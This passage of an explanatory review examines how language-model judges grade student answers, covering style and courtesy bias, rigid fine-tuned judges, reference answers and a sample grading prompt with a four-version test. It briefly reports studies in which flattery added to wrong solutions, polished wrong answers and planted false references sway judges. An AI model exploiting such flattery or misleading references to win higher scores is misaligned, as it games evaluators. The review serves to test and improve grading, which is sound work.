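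The mathematics results are weak evidence that the models grade informal language fairly. Both models gave most mathematics answers nearly full marks, and their scores had almost no correlation with the researchers' own. Giving every answer full marks would show no bias against informal language, but it wouldn't be useful grading. The experiment also had only 20 questions per subject, so an effect needed a d of about 0.47 to reach significance, and the experiment could easily have missed smaller ones. Llama deducted an average of 0.35 points from informal mathematics answers, but this was not significant because the deductions varied so much between answers.

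Jadhav and colleagues suggest that the penalties come from pretraining, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. Most of that text is formal, and the informal part includes many low-quality posts, so a model could learn to associate slang with poor work. They didn't test this explanation, but it is a plausible alternative to preference training. If it is right, replacing the preference data would not remove the penalties.

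### Courtesy

This experiment comes closest to testing politeness with its informal language, but "boom x = 4" is casual, not rude. No study seems to vary courtesy itself in student answers. The nearest experiment is *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which took wrong mathematics solutions written by GPT-4o and added flattery and other appeals. These additions had small and mixed effects on the scores of prompted judges.

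Researchers could easily test the effect of courteous phrases directly by adding them to real exam answers or removing them, then having JudgeLM and several human markers grade both versions. They would need to include wrong answers as well as right ones.

### Essays and proofs

Whether a style penalty is a mistake depends on what the assignment is meant to test. Slang doesn't affect whether a proof is valid, so a marker who deducts two points for "boom" is marking the wrong thing. But an essay is partly a test of writing, and many rubrics reward an appropriate tone, so a human examiner who takes two points off an informal essay might be following the rubric correctly.

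In Jadhav and colleagues' experiment, the penalty was a mistake because the prompt ruled out style as a criterion. However, content is harder to hold constant in an essay than in an arithmetic problem, because a rewrite that replaces a precise word with a vague one may weaken the argument as well as the style.

Small penalties can matter in essay marking because human marks are often close together. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) gives examples of university essays on the history and philosophy of physics, in which the essay near the 5th percentile had an average human mark of 12.2 out of 20 and the one near the 95th had 14.2. A one-mark deduction for style would have moved the middle essay, at 13.4, into the bottom quarter.

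Kim and Kim (2024), in *Can Language Models Evaluate Human Written Text?*, tested a wider range of writing. They collected 100 texts, 63 in Korean and 37 in English, that 32 Korean students had written between the ages of 11 and 19. They prompted GPT-4-Turbo to score each text from 1 to 5 on five criteria, using software from the Prometheus project but not the Prometheus model. The students then said whether each judgement of their work was reasonable.

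| Criterion | Average score | Reasonable | Too critical | Too optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 3.24 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| Grammaticality | 3.63 | 87% | 8% | 5% |
| Consistency | 4.00 | 82% | 4% | 14% |
| Coherence | 3.77 | 81% | 13% | 6% |
| Relevance | 3.89 | 77% | 4% | 19% |

Students have a stake in their own marks, but on relevance they called GPT-4-Turbo too generous far more often than too harsh. They approved most of the fluency scores, although 72 of the 100 texts got a 3 for fluency. Most students may have found a middling score reasonable, so their approval doesn't show that the judge could tell fluent writing from clumsy writing.

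Students' acceptance of the judgements varied more by type of writing than by criterion. They accepted the judgements for 95% of descriptive essays and 92% of scientific reports, but only 36% of argumentative essays and 20% of diaries. The last two figures are based on only 11 argumentative essays and 5 diaries.

Kim and Kim noticed that personal texts were often informal and that GPT-4-Turbo marked them down for this under coherence and consistency, although Kim and Kim thought informality should not affect those scores. This is evidence from real student writing that tone can affect a judge model's scores for other qualities. The rubric may have contributed, however, because its consistency criterion covered consistency in "style, tone, and tense".

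### Human markers and style

Human markers are sensitive to style too. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* compared human marks with those of prompted judges on three large sets of real essays. In one set of 24,728 essays by American school students, essay length correlated more strongly with human marks (0.71) than with Llama-3.1-70B's marks (0.47).

This doesn't hold for all essays. In a set of essays by learners of English, length correlated at 0.18 with the human marks and at 0.33 with the model's. In a third set, the two correlations were nearly equal. As with the Arena votes, these correlations don't prove that the human graders or the model rewarded length for its own sake.

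*Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* cites two studies in which the link between length and marks was slightly stronger among experienced raters than among novices, so experience may not weaken that link. It also notes that automated scoring systems usually imitate human marks and can inherit any biases in them.

*Spelling Errors in Brief Computer-Mediated Texts Implicitly Lead to Linearly Additive Penalties* reviews research showing that readers who notice typing errors tend to think the author less able and the text less trustworthy. Those were ordinary readers, but examiners may react the same way.

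Models can grade grammar much more strictly than people do. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* asked Llama-3.1-70B to score the English learners' essays from 1 to 5 on separate traits, giving it only the names of the traits. Its scores were on average 1.04 points lower than the human ones for grammar, but only 0.12 lower for cohesion. Human raters may make allowances for learners that a model does not make unless it is told who wrote the essay.

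Jadhav and colleagues did not have human graders mark the altered essays. Human graders might have deducted as many points as Llama did, or more. So the experiment shows that the models did not follow an instruction, but it does not show that students would be better off with a human grader.

### Marking in real courses

In *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025), Poličar, Curk and colleagues used six prompted judges in a bioinformatics course of 119 students at the University of Ljubljana. About 94% of those who submitted work agreed to take part. They answered 36 written questions over the semester and did not know whether a model or a teaching assistant had graded each answer. The models' marks counted towards their final grades, but students could ask for a human review.

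To check the marking, the researchers compared the models with teaching assistants on 670 answers. For each answer, a model decided which criteria in the rubric the student had met. Five of the models were right about 85% to 90% of the time. The sixth, Llama-8B, was right 75% of the time. It is the same size as the model that did best in the Spanish study and belongs to the same family.

Most of the questions were easy, with an average mark of about 0.83 out of 1, which made generous graders look more accurate. On the four hard questions, where the average was 0.40, most of the models were noticeably more generous than the teaching assistants. Llama-8B gave too many marks to about 45% of the answers to these questions and too few to about 5%.

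The study also tested the tone of the feedback to students, though not the tone of their answers. GPT-4o-mini rewrote some of the teaching assistants' comments in the style of ChatGPT without changing their content. Students rated the feedback on 1,527 answers and showed no significant overall preference for the rewritten comments.

Stronger models can grade very well. On the computer vision exam, Habibullah and colleagues' best prompted judge, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, differed from the average of two human graders by 1.64 points out of 35, while the two humans differed from each other by 2.61. This comparison favours the model, because averaging two people's marks removes some of their individual errors, so the researchers also ran a test that treated the model as one of three graders. Of the six combinations of model and prompt with a difference below 2.61 points in the first comparison,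 three did better than a human grader in this test and three did about as well.

A smaller check on science answers gave a similar result. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), GPT-4o scored the answers as a prompted judge, and the researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of raters. Alpha was 0.740 among the human raters and 0.752 with GPT-4o included.

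None of these three studies altered the style of the answers. A model's marks could closely match those of human markers and still share their bias toward well-written answers.

### Judging feedback to students

In two studies that people might cite as evidence about grading, a model judged text written for students rather than by them. *Open Source Language Models Can Provide Feedback* (Koutcheme, Hellas and colleagues, 2024) prompted GPT-4 to judge 150 pieces of feedback that GPT-3.5 had written to explain the faults in students' programs. A human expert had already assessed the same feedback.

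| Criterion | Expert said yes | GPT-4 said yes | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions every real fault | 82 | 113 | 0.48 |
| Mentions no imaginary fault | 78 | 106 | 0.40 |

GPT-4 was too positive. It accepted nearly all the feedback that the expert considered complete, but by the published figures it also accepted about 35 of the 68 pieces that the expert considered incomplete. This doesn't show that the tone of GPT-3.5's feedback influenced GPT-4, although some of that feedback may have been pleasant to read. Koutcheme and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have missed some of the programs' faults itself, and point out that the single expert may sometimes have been wrong.

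Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses*, got better agreement from a prompted judge that was given an expert's answer as a reference. The judge scored 100 AI-written replies to students' questions from 0 to 5. Its score matched an expert's in 55% of cases and was within one point in about 92%. The rank correlation was 0.80, so its scores separated good replies from bad ones.

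Half of these replies were long and padded, and the other half were short but incomplete, so a judge that simply rewarded length would have done badly. But Van Mullem and colleagues had refined the judge's prompt using the expert's scores for the same 100 replies, so agreement on new ones would probably be lower. The replies also came from language models, so they are more like the chatbot answers that judge models are trained on than like students' exam answers.

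## Whether prompts and reference answers correct the judge

A university unhappy with an automatic grader would probably rewrite the prompt before replacing the model. Ramirez-Garcia and colleagues tried a small change, replacing "helpfulness" with "factuality" in JudgeLM's prompt, but its marks were still poor. Huang, Bu and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* that such changes have little effect on judge models because fine-tuning ties the models to the format of their training data.

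### Judge models outside their training format

Huang and colleagues ran JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and the original Prometheus on one another's test sets, changing the prompts as little as possible. On the first three test sets, the judge compares two answers, and the figures are rates of agreement with the labels. On the Prometheus test set, the judge grades single answers, and the figures are correlations.

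| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 |

The last column is closest to marking schoolwork, and JudgeLM did worst there. Prometheus did very badly at comparing answers, partly because of the format. When the researchers had it grade the two answers separately and compared the grades, its agreement on JudgeLM's test rose from 24.6% to 54.2%.

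They also tried LLMBar's misleading pairs, in which the wrong answer is the more polished one. Depending on the set, JudgeLM chose the right answer in 23.1% to 46.8% of pairs, and GPT-4 in 64.2% to 76.6%. This is direct evidence that JudgeLM can prefer an attractive answer to a correct one, although the attraction could be length or fluency as easily as tone. How often it does so is less certain, because Zhu and colleagues reported 56.1% on Chat Hard, which includes the same pairs. The two teams may have counted ties differently.

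An earlier version of the paper, by Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), suggests that judges favor fluent text because they were trained to generate it. A judge built on DeBERTa, a small model that doesn't generate text, did a little better on these pairs (26.9% to 55.3% correct, depending on the set). But it still got most pairs wrong in three of the four sets, so training to generate text can't be the whole explanation.

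### Asking for factuality

The researchers tested whether a prompt can make a judge focus on one quality. On HaluEval, a set of answers with and without invented facts, they compared each judge's usual prompt with one adapted to factuality.

| Judge and prompt | Question answering | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J, usual prompt | 59.6% | 53.5% | 64.5% |
| Auto-J, factuality prompt | 58.3% | 53.1% | 63.1% |
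| Prometheus-7B, usual prompt | 48.9% | 46.6% | 53.4% |
| Prometheus-7B, factuality prompt | 47.9% | 44.5% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4 | 72.5% | 72.0% | 84.5% |

The factuality prompt made both judges very slightly worse. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models have lost their general ability to understand instructions, but their own safety results don't fit this. An adapted prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy on a set of answer pairs about safety from 71.8% to 86.9%, so at least one judge model responded to a new instruction.

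Auto-J may have been unable to tell which claims were false, in which case no instruction would have helped. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, got a similar result from GPT-5.4, a far stronger model with no special training as a judge. They added a sentence to its prompt that varied with the category of RewardBench 2. For factuality, the sentence was an instruction to focus on whether the response was factually correct and free of false claims, and accuracy did not change significantly. For mathematics, a sentence about valid reasoning and correct steps raised accuracy by 12 points. An instruction can make a judge check a calculation more carefully, but it can't supply facts the judge lacks.

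Huang and colleagues tested JudgeLM only on the safety pairs, not on factuality. It scored 82.5% with a single prompt, so it is still unknown whether including "factuality" in the prompt changes JudgeLM's marks.

### Adding examples and reasoning

Two common ways to improve a prompt are to include worked examples and to ask the model to reason before answering. Huang and colleagues tried both, with two to four examples from the training data. These are the results on PandaLM's human-labelled test.

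| Judge | Usual prompt | Reasoning first | Examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 68.2% | 68.0% | 41.1% |
| PandaLM-7B | 69.0% | 68.0% | 69.0% |
| Auto-J-13B | 72.2% | – | 68.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.4% | 70.0% | 70.7% |
| GPT-4 | 75.8% | 77.1% | 64.9% |

According to the paper, both strategies greatly improved the general-purpose models, but GPT-4 lost almost 11 points when given examples, and JudgeLM lost 27. Examples are evidently risky for any judge, and much more so for JudgeLM.

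The clearest evidence for the researchers' argument is easy to miss in the reasoning column. JudgeLM and PandaLM didn't follow the instruction to reason first and produced their verdicts in the usual format, so the experiment can't show that reasoning is useless.

Training can make a judge explain before it scores, even if a prompt can't, but in the small trial by Zhu and colleagues this made almost no difference to agreement with GPT-4. The judge that explained first favoured the answer shown first less often (15.1% of cases instead of 19.8%) but the second more often (10.6% instead of 6.7%), so the total number of reversals barely changed. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment and got 82.3% with explanations first, compared with 82.7% for a judge trained without explanations. Explanations written by OpenAI's o1-preview, a model built for reasoning, lowered the figure to 78.0%, perhaps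 because they were written to justify scores that GPT-4 had already given.

### Does fine-tuning produce a classifier?

Huang and colleagues attribute the rigidity to fine-tuning, which they argue turns a language model into a classifier, a program that only sorts inputs into fixed categories. They trained one copy of Vicuna on JudgeLM's data in the usual way, and another with its text output replaced by a layer that could produce only a verdict. The two scored 82.4% and 82.2% on JudgeLM's test. DeBERTa, at about a twentieth of the size, scored 81.3%. The three models' verdicts were much closer to one another than to GPT-4's.

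This shows that a model can imitate GPT-4's verdicts on this test without being able to write a sentence, but not that Vicuna lost its other abilities. We would expect three models trained on the same labels to agree anyway. JudgeLM's failure to change its output format is better evidence of that loss. But imitation doesn't always produce the narrowest judges. When Singh and colleagues tested judges on new questions, those trained purely by imitation, as JudgeLM was, usually lost the least accuracy.

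Small general-purpose models can be just as unresponsive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) prompted Qwen2.5-7B to judge whether answers to medical questions met a criterion. They then reversed the criterion and kept the answer the same. This should have reversed every verdict, but it reversed only 16.8% of verdicts on one chatbot's answers and 32.2% on another's. When they kept the criterion and replaced a good answer with one written to violate that criterion, the verdict changed in 37.7% of 493 pairs.

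Another small model wrote the reversed criteria and the altered answers, so some of the pairs were probably faulty. Even so, a judge about the same size as JudgeLM that had not been trained to judge often failed to do what it was asked. Bagaria and colleagues deny that limited model capacity is the cause, but they tested only one judge. Some of the rigidity that Huang and colleagues attribute to fine-tuning could come from the model's size.

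In the 2024 version of their study, Huang and colleagues also tested a workaround for a rigid judge. They measured JudgeLM's confidence in each verdict and sent the half of the cases with the lowest confidence to GPT-4. Average accuracy over four test sets rose from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to the 78.9% GPT-4 achieved alone. A university could send the uncertain half to a teacher instead.

### References in JudgeLM's training

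JudgeLM responds better to reference answers than to instructions. Zhu and colleagues trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 3,500 examples with references, without them, or with a mixture of the two. They tested each version with and without references, measuring its agreement with GPT-4.

| Training examples | Tested without references | Tested with references |
|---|---|---|
| Without references | 75.87% | 73.09% |
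| With references | 75.69% | 80.15% |
| Mixed | 76.86% | 80.35% |

The judge trained without references performed worse when it was given the correct answer. It also favoured whichever answer came first in 29.4% of cases, up from 19.8%, so the extra text seems to have interfered with its judgments. Mixed training removed the problem, and the released JudgeLM was trained this way on the full dataset.

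GPT-4's own scores changed when it saw a reference, so a judge that does better with references is partly matching a different target. Also, 80% agreement with GPT-4 doesn't mean 80% of verdicts are correct.

JudgeLM's training was more likely to teach it to use references than instructions, because the references changed from one example to the next and helped to predict GPT-4's scores. Zhu and colleagues give an example in which changing the reference changes JudgeLM's preference without further training. This suggests that the reference was a more promising tool for Ramirez-Garcia and colleagues than the word "factuality", but the single-answer method presented the reference as a rival student's work.

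### Comparing instead of knowing

A judge given a reference answer only has to check the student's answer against it, instead of first working out the right answer itself. For the question about quadratic complexity, the judge has to recognise that "double the list = 4x the work" describes the same relation as "steps grow with the square of n". In the earlier calculation about shortcuts, the reference reduces the noise in the judge's estimate of correctness.

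Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much a reference answer helps the judge in *No Free Labels*. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six language models answered all 200. Three people marked each response, counting it as wrong if any part was wrong, and the researchers dropped the 14% of responses without a clear consensus.

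Five of the models then judged the responses with no reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, or with a human's. The table shows how closely three of these models agreed with the human verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa, when they graded one response at a time.

| Judge | Questions | No reference | Own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Judge had answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
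| GPT-4o | Judge had answered wrongly | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Judge had answered correctly | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Judge had answered wrongly | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Judge had answered correctly | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Judge had answered wrongly | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

When a judge couldn't answer a question itself, its verdicts without a reference answer were little better than chance. Giving it a human-written reference answer fixed most of this problem. With a human-written reference, a small Qwen model also agreed with the experts more than GPT-4o did without one. This is encouraging for a university that wants to run a small model on its own computers.

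The judge's own answer was a poor substitute for a reference answer. *Do Before You Judge*, a 2025 study of judges that answer the question first, explains that a judge's own answer helps it catch errors if that answer is right, but otherwise the judge uses it as a faulty reference and marks down correct answers.

A reference needs to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of reference across all five judges, using the questions that GPT-4o answered correctly. Kappa was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers after people had confirmed them, a difference within the margins of error. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with a reference from an unrelated question, but only 0.21 with a subtly wrong one.

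Reference answers are worth checking. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 references supplied with the MT-Bench questions, all written by GPT-4, were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. The references in the Spanish study, which Llama helped to write, were at least checked by a person.

### References that mislead

A judge may follow a wrong reference or ignore it, and neither is reliably good for students. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested judges that check the values an AI agent passes to its software tools. The researchers replaced the correct value in the reference with a wrong one and changed nothing else. On two of three benchmarks, the four judges then accepted correct values 15 to 57 percentage points less often and wrong values 20 to 58 points more often.

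Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found the opposite problem when they replaced the references for factual questions with wrong answers and measured whether judges still marked according to the reference. With random replacements on science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy by that standard fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. It often rejected answers that matched the reference because the false reference conflicted with its own knowledge. GPT-5 followed the reference much more consistently, and its accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

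The two results are compatible. GPT-4o has a lot of knowledge about school science, but the right value for a tool depends on the details of a particular task, so a judge has little knowledge there to check the reference against. Lee and colleagues also found that judges followed references more closely on facts that change quickly. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) likewise concludes that how judges respond depends on the task and the form of the misleading signal.

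Overriding the reference is useful when the answer key is wrong, but unfair when the course uses its own convention, such as starting the natural numbers at 1 when the judge starts them at 0. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4o firmer instructions to follow the reference, which cut the loss of accuracy on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason first increased the loss to 66.2 points, apparently because reasoning made it rely more on what it had learned in training.

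A correct reference can also mislead a judge if other answers are correct too. The Spanish study's reference for quadratic complexity mentions nested loops. Answer A in the earlier example is correct but doesn't mention loops, so a judge that compares the texts closely might mark it down. Conversely, a student could write that nested loops always make an algorithm quadratic, which matches the reference's vocabulary but is false. If the inner loop always runs three times, the work grows only in proportion to n. Krumdick and colleagues chose questions with unambiguous answers, so their results don't show how often a correct reference misleads a judge. Listing several acceptable answers is a sensible precaution.

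### Polite instructions and polite answers

General-purpose judges are easier to steer with prompts than JudgeLM, but the effect of a change in wording is hard to predict. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (September 2026) varied the politeness of the instructions while keeping the judged texts the same, so it did not test whether judges reward polite answers.

Eight prompted judges scored the relevance of 3,498 search results from 0 to 3. Their instructions were written at five levels of politeness, with three wordings for each level. One of the rudest was "Score this passage. Don't waste my time with explanations." Seven judges showed small or irregular changes. The eighth, DeepSeek V4 Flash, agreed better with human raters when the instructions were either very rude or very deferential. Its kappa rose from 0.43 to about 0.48 in both cases.

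DeepSeek had been too lenient, and both extremes made it stricter. The researchers express this with a simple formula. Let Δ be the judge's average score under neutral instructions minus the human average, and D the change in its average caused by the new tone. The change in its distance from the human average is

A = |Δ + D| − |Δ|

A negative A means the judge has moved closer to the human standard. DeepSeek's scores were 0.54 points too high (Δ = 0.54), so a tone that lowered them by a hypothetical 0.20 would give A = −0.20. In the Spanish study, Llama with reference answers was already 0.82 points too strict, so the same tone would make its marks worse, giving A = |−0.82 − 0.20| − 0.82 = +0.20. Across the seven judges that don't reason at length, A tended to predict whether agreement rose or fell (rank correlation of −0.68).

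The quality of the rankings hardly changed, which suggests that tone affected how harshly DeepSeek graded more than how well it told good results from bad. The rude prompts also discouraged explanations, so rudeness alone may not explain the effect.

Additions to a prompt that seem sensible can also make results worse. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added general rules to prompts for two small models. The rules raised Qwen 2.5's score on extracting data from 4 to 22 out of 30, but lowered its score on answering questions from supplied sources from 26 to 9. Llama 3's score on the same question-answering task rose from 19 to 22. The tests were small and the models weren't grading anything, but a teacher who revises a grading prompt by intuition takes the same risk.

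### A grading prompt for one question

The prompt below is for a general-purpose model and uses the question about quadratic complexity.

> Grade one student's answer from 0 to 4.
>
> **Question:** What is the primary characteristic of an algorithm with quadratic complexity?
>
> **Course material:** The number of steps grows with the square of the input size, n. Doubling n roughly quadruples the work. A common cause is a loop inside another loop, with both running n times.
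>
> **Reference answer:** The number of steps grows in proportion to n squared. Also accept that doubling the input roughly quadruples the work. The student need not mention loops.
>
> **Scores:**
> 0: No attempt, or unrelated to the question.
> 1: Gives a wrong growth rate, or only repeats that the growth is "quadratic".
> 2: Says that work grows faster than the input, without saying how fast.
> 3: Gives the correct growth rate.
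> 4: Gives the correct growth rate and a correct example or consequence.
>
> Ignore spelling, grammar, length, courtesy and tone. Credit a technical term only if the student uses it to say something correct.
>
> Quote the words that describe how the work grows, explain whether they are true, then give the score.

A reference answer checked by the teacher has the best evidence, from Krumdick and colleagues. The list of alternatives addresses the problem of correct answers that look different from the reference, though none of these experiments compared such a list with a single reference.

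The rubric specifies how to score a circular answer, which JudgeLM's prompt did not. Evidence that rubrics improve accuracy is mixed. Lail and Markham found that a specific criterion clearly helped in mathematics, but the small judge in Bagaria and colleagues' study often did not follow its criterion. The teacher should write the rubric, since Llama did worse in the Spanish study when it wrote its own.

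The evidence for giving the judge course material is the weakest. The material shows the judge which conventions the course uses, but Llama gave a zero to a correct answer about digit sums even though it had the lesson content. A few relevant sentences are probably safer than a whole lecture.

The instruction on style is harmless but unreliable. Jadhav and colleagues' graders penalised informal essays despite a similar instruction. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* cites a similar failure, in which judges moved towards earlier scores despite instructions to disregard them. That failure is also a reason to leave any previous mark out of the prompt, including the pre-filled 4 that JudgeLM needs.

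In Huang and colleagues' tests, asking for reasons before the score helped GPT-3.5 and slightly helped GPT-4. The request for a quotation is meant to let a teacher quickly see whether the judge has misread the answer, but it isn't based on an experiment.

Averaging scores from several runs of the same prompt may also help. When Lail and Markham averaged eight runs with GPT-5.4, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 81.5%. Their test counted ties as errors, and ties fell from 20.4% to 4.5%, so the whole gain could come from averaging producing finer scores. For a single student's mark, the main benefit would be less random variation.

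### A check with four versions of each answer

A teacher can test a grader by giving it the same answers in four versions. For the quadratic question, these could be:

- **Right and blunt:** "Steps go up with n squared. Double the list, 4x the work."
- **Right and courteous:** "Thank you for the question. Steps go up with n squared. Double the list, 4x the work. I hope this helps."
- **Wrong and blunt:** "Steps double with each extra item. Add one to the list, 2x the work."
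- **Wrong and courteous:** "Thank you for the question. Steps double with each extra item. Add one to the list, 2x the work. I hope this helps."

The grader should see each version in a separate request so that it can't compare them. Call the average scores RB, RC, WB and WC, in the order above. The effects of courtesy and correctness are then

courtesy = [(RC − RB) + (WC − WB)] / 2

correctness = [(RB − WB) + (RC − WC)] / 2

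Subtracting the first from the second gives

correctness − courtesy = RB − WC

Subtracting the score of the wrong, courteous answer from that of the right, blunt one shows whether correctness or courtesy affects the grade more. A negative difference means courtesy outweighs correctness. The results below are for three invented graders.

| | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Grader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and blunt | 3.6 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
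| Right and courteous | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Wrong and blunt | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Wrong and courteous | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Courtesy effect | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Correctness effect | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Right and blunt minus wrong and courteous | 2.3 | −0.5 | 0.0 |

Grader 1 gives a small bonus for courtesy but is usable. Grader 2 fits the complaint about politeness exactly. Grader 3 resembles JudgeLM in the Spanish study, and shows no courtesy effect only because it gives everything the same mark. A teacher who tested courtesy but not correctness would think Grader 3 was the fairest of the three.

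The check needs more than one question because the courtesy effect may vary between questions. If it varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, its average over 20 questions has a standard error of 0.5 / √20 = 0.11, so the check would miss effects much smaller than 0.2. Having a colleague also mark all the versions, without knowing the purpose, would help show whether people give the same bonus for courtesy.

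The courteous versions are also longer. To rule out length as the cause, the teacher can add a version with neutral phrases of the same length, such as "This is my answer to question four." Repeating the whole check without the instruction on style would show whether that instruction affects the grades.
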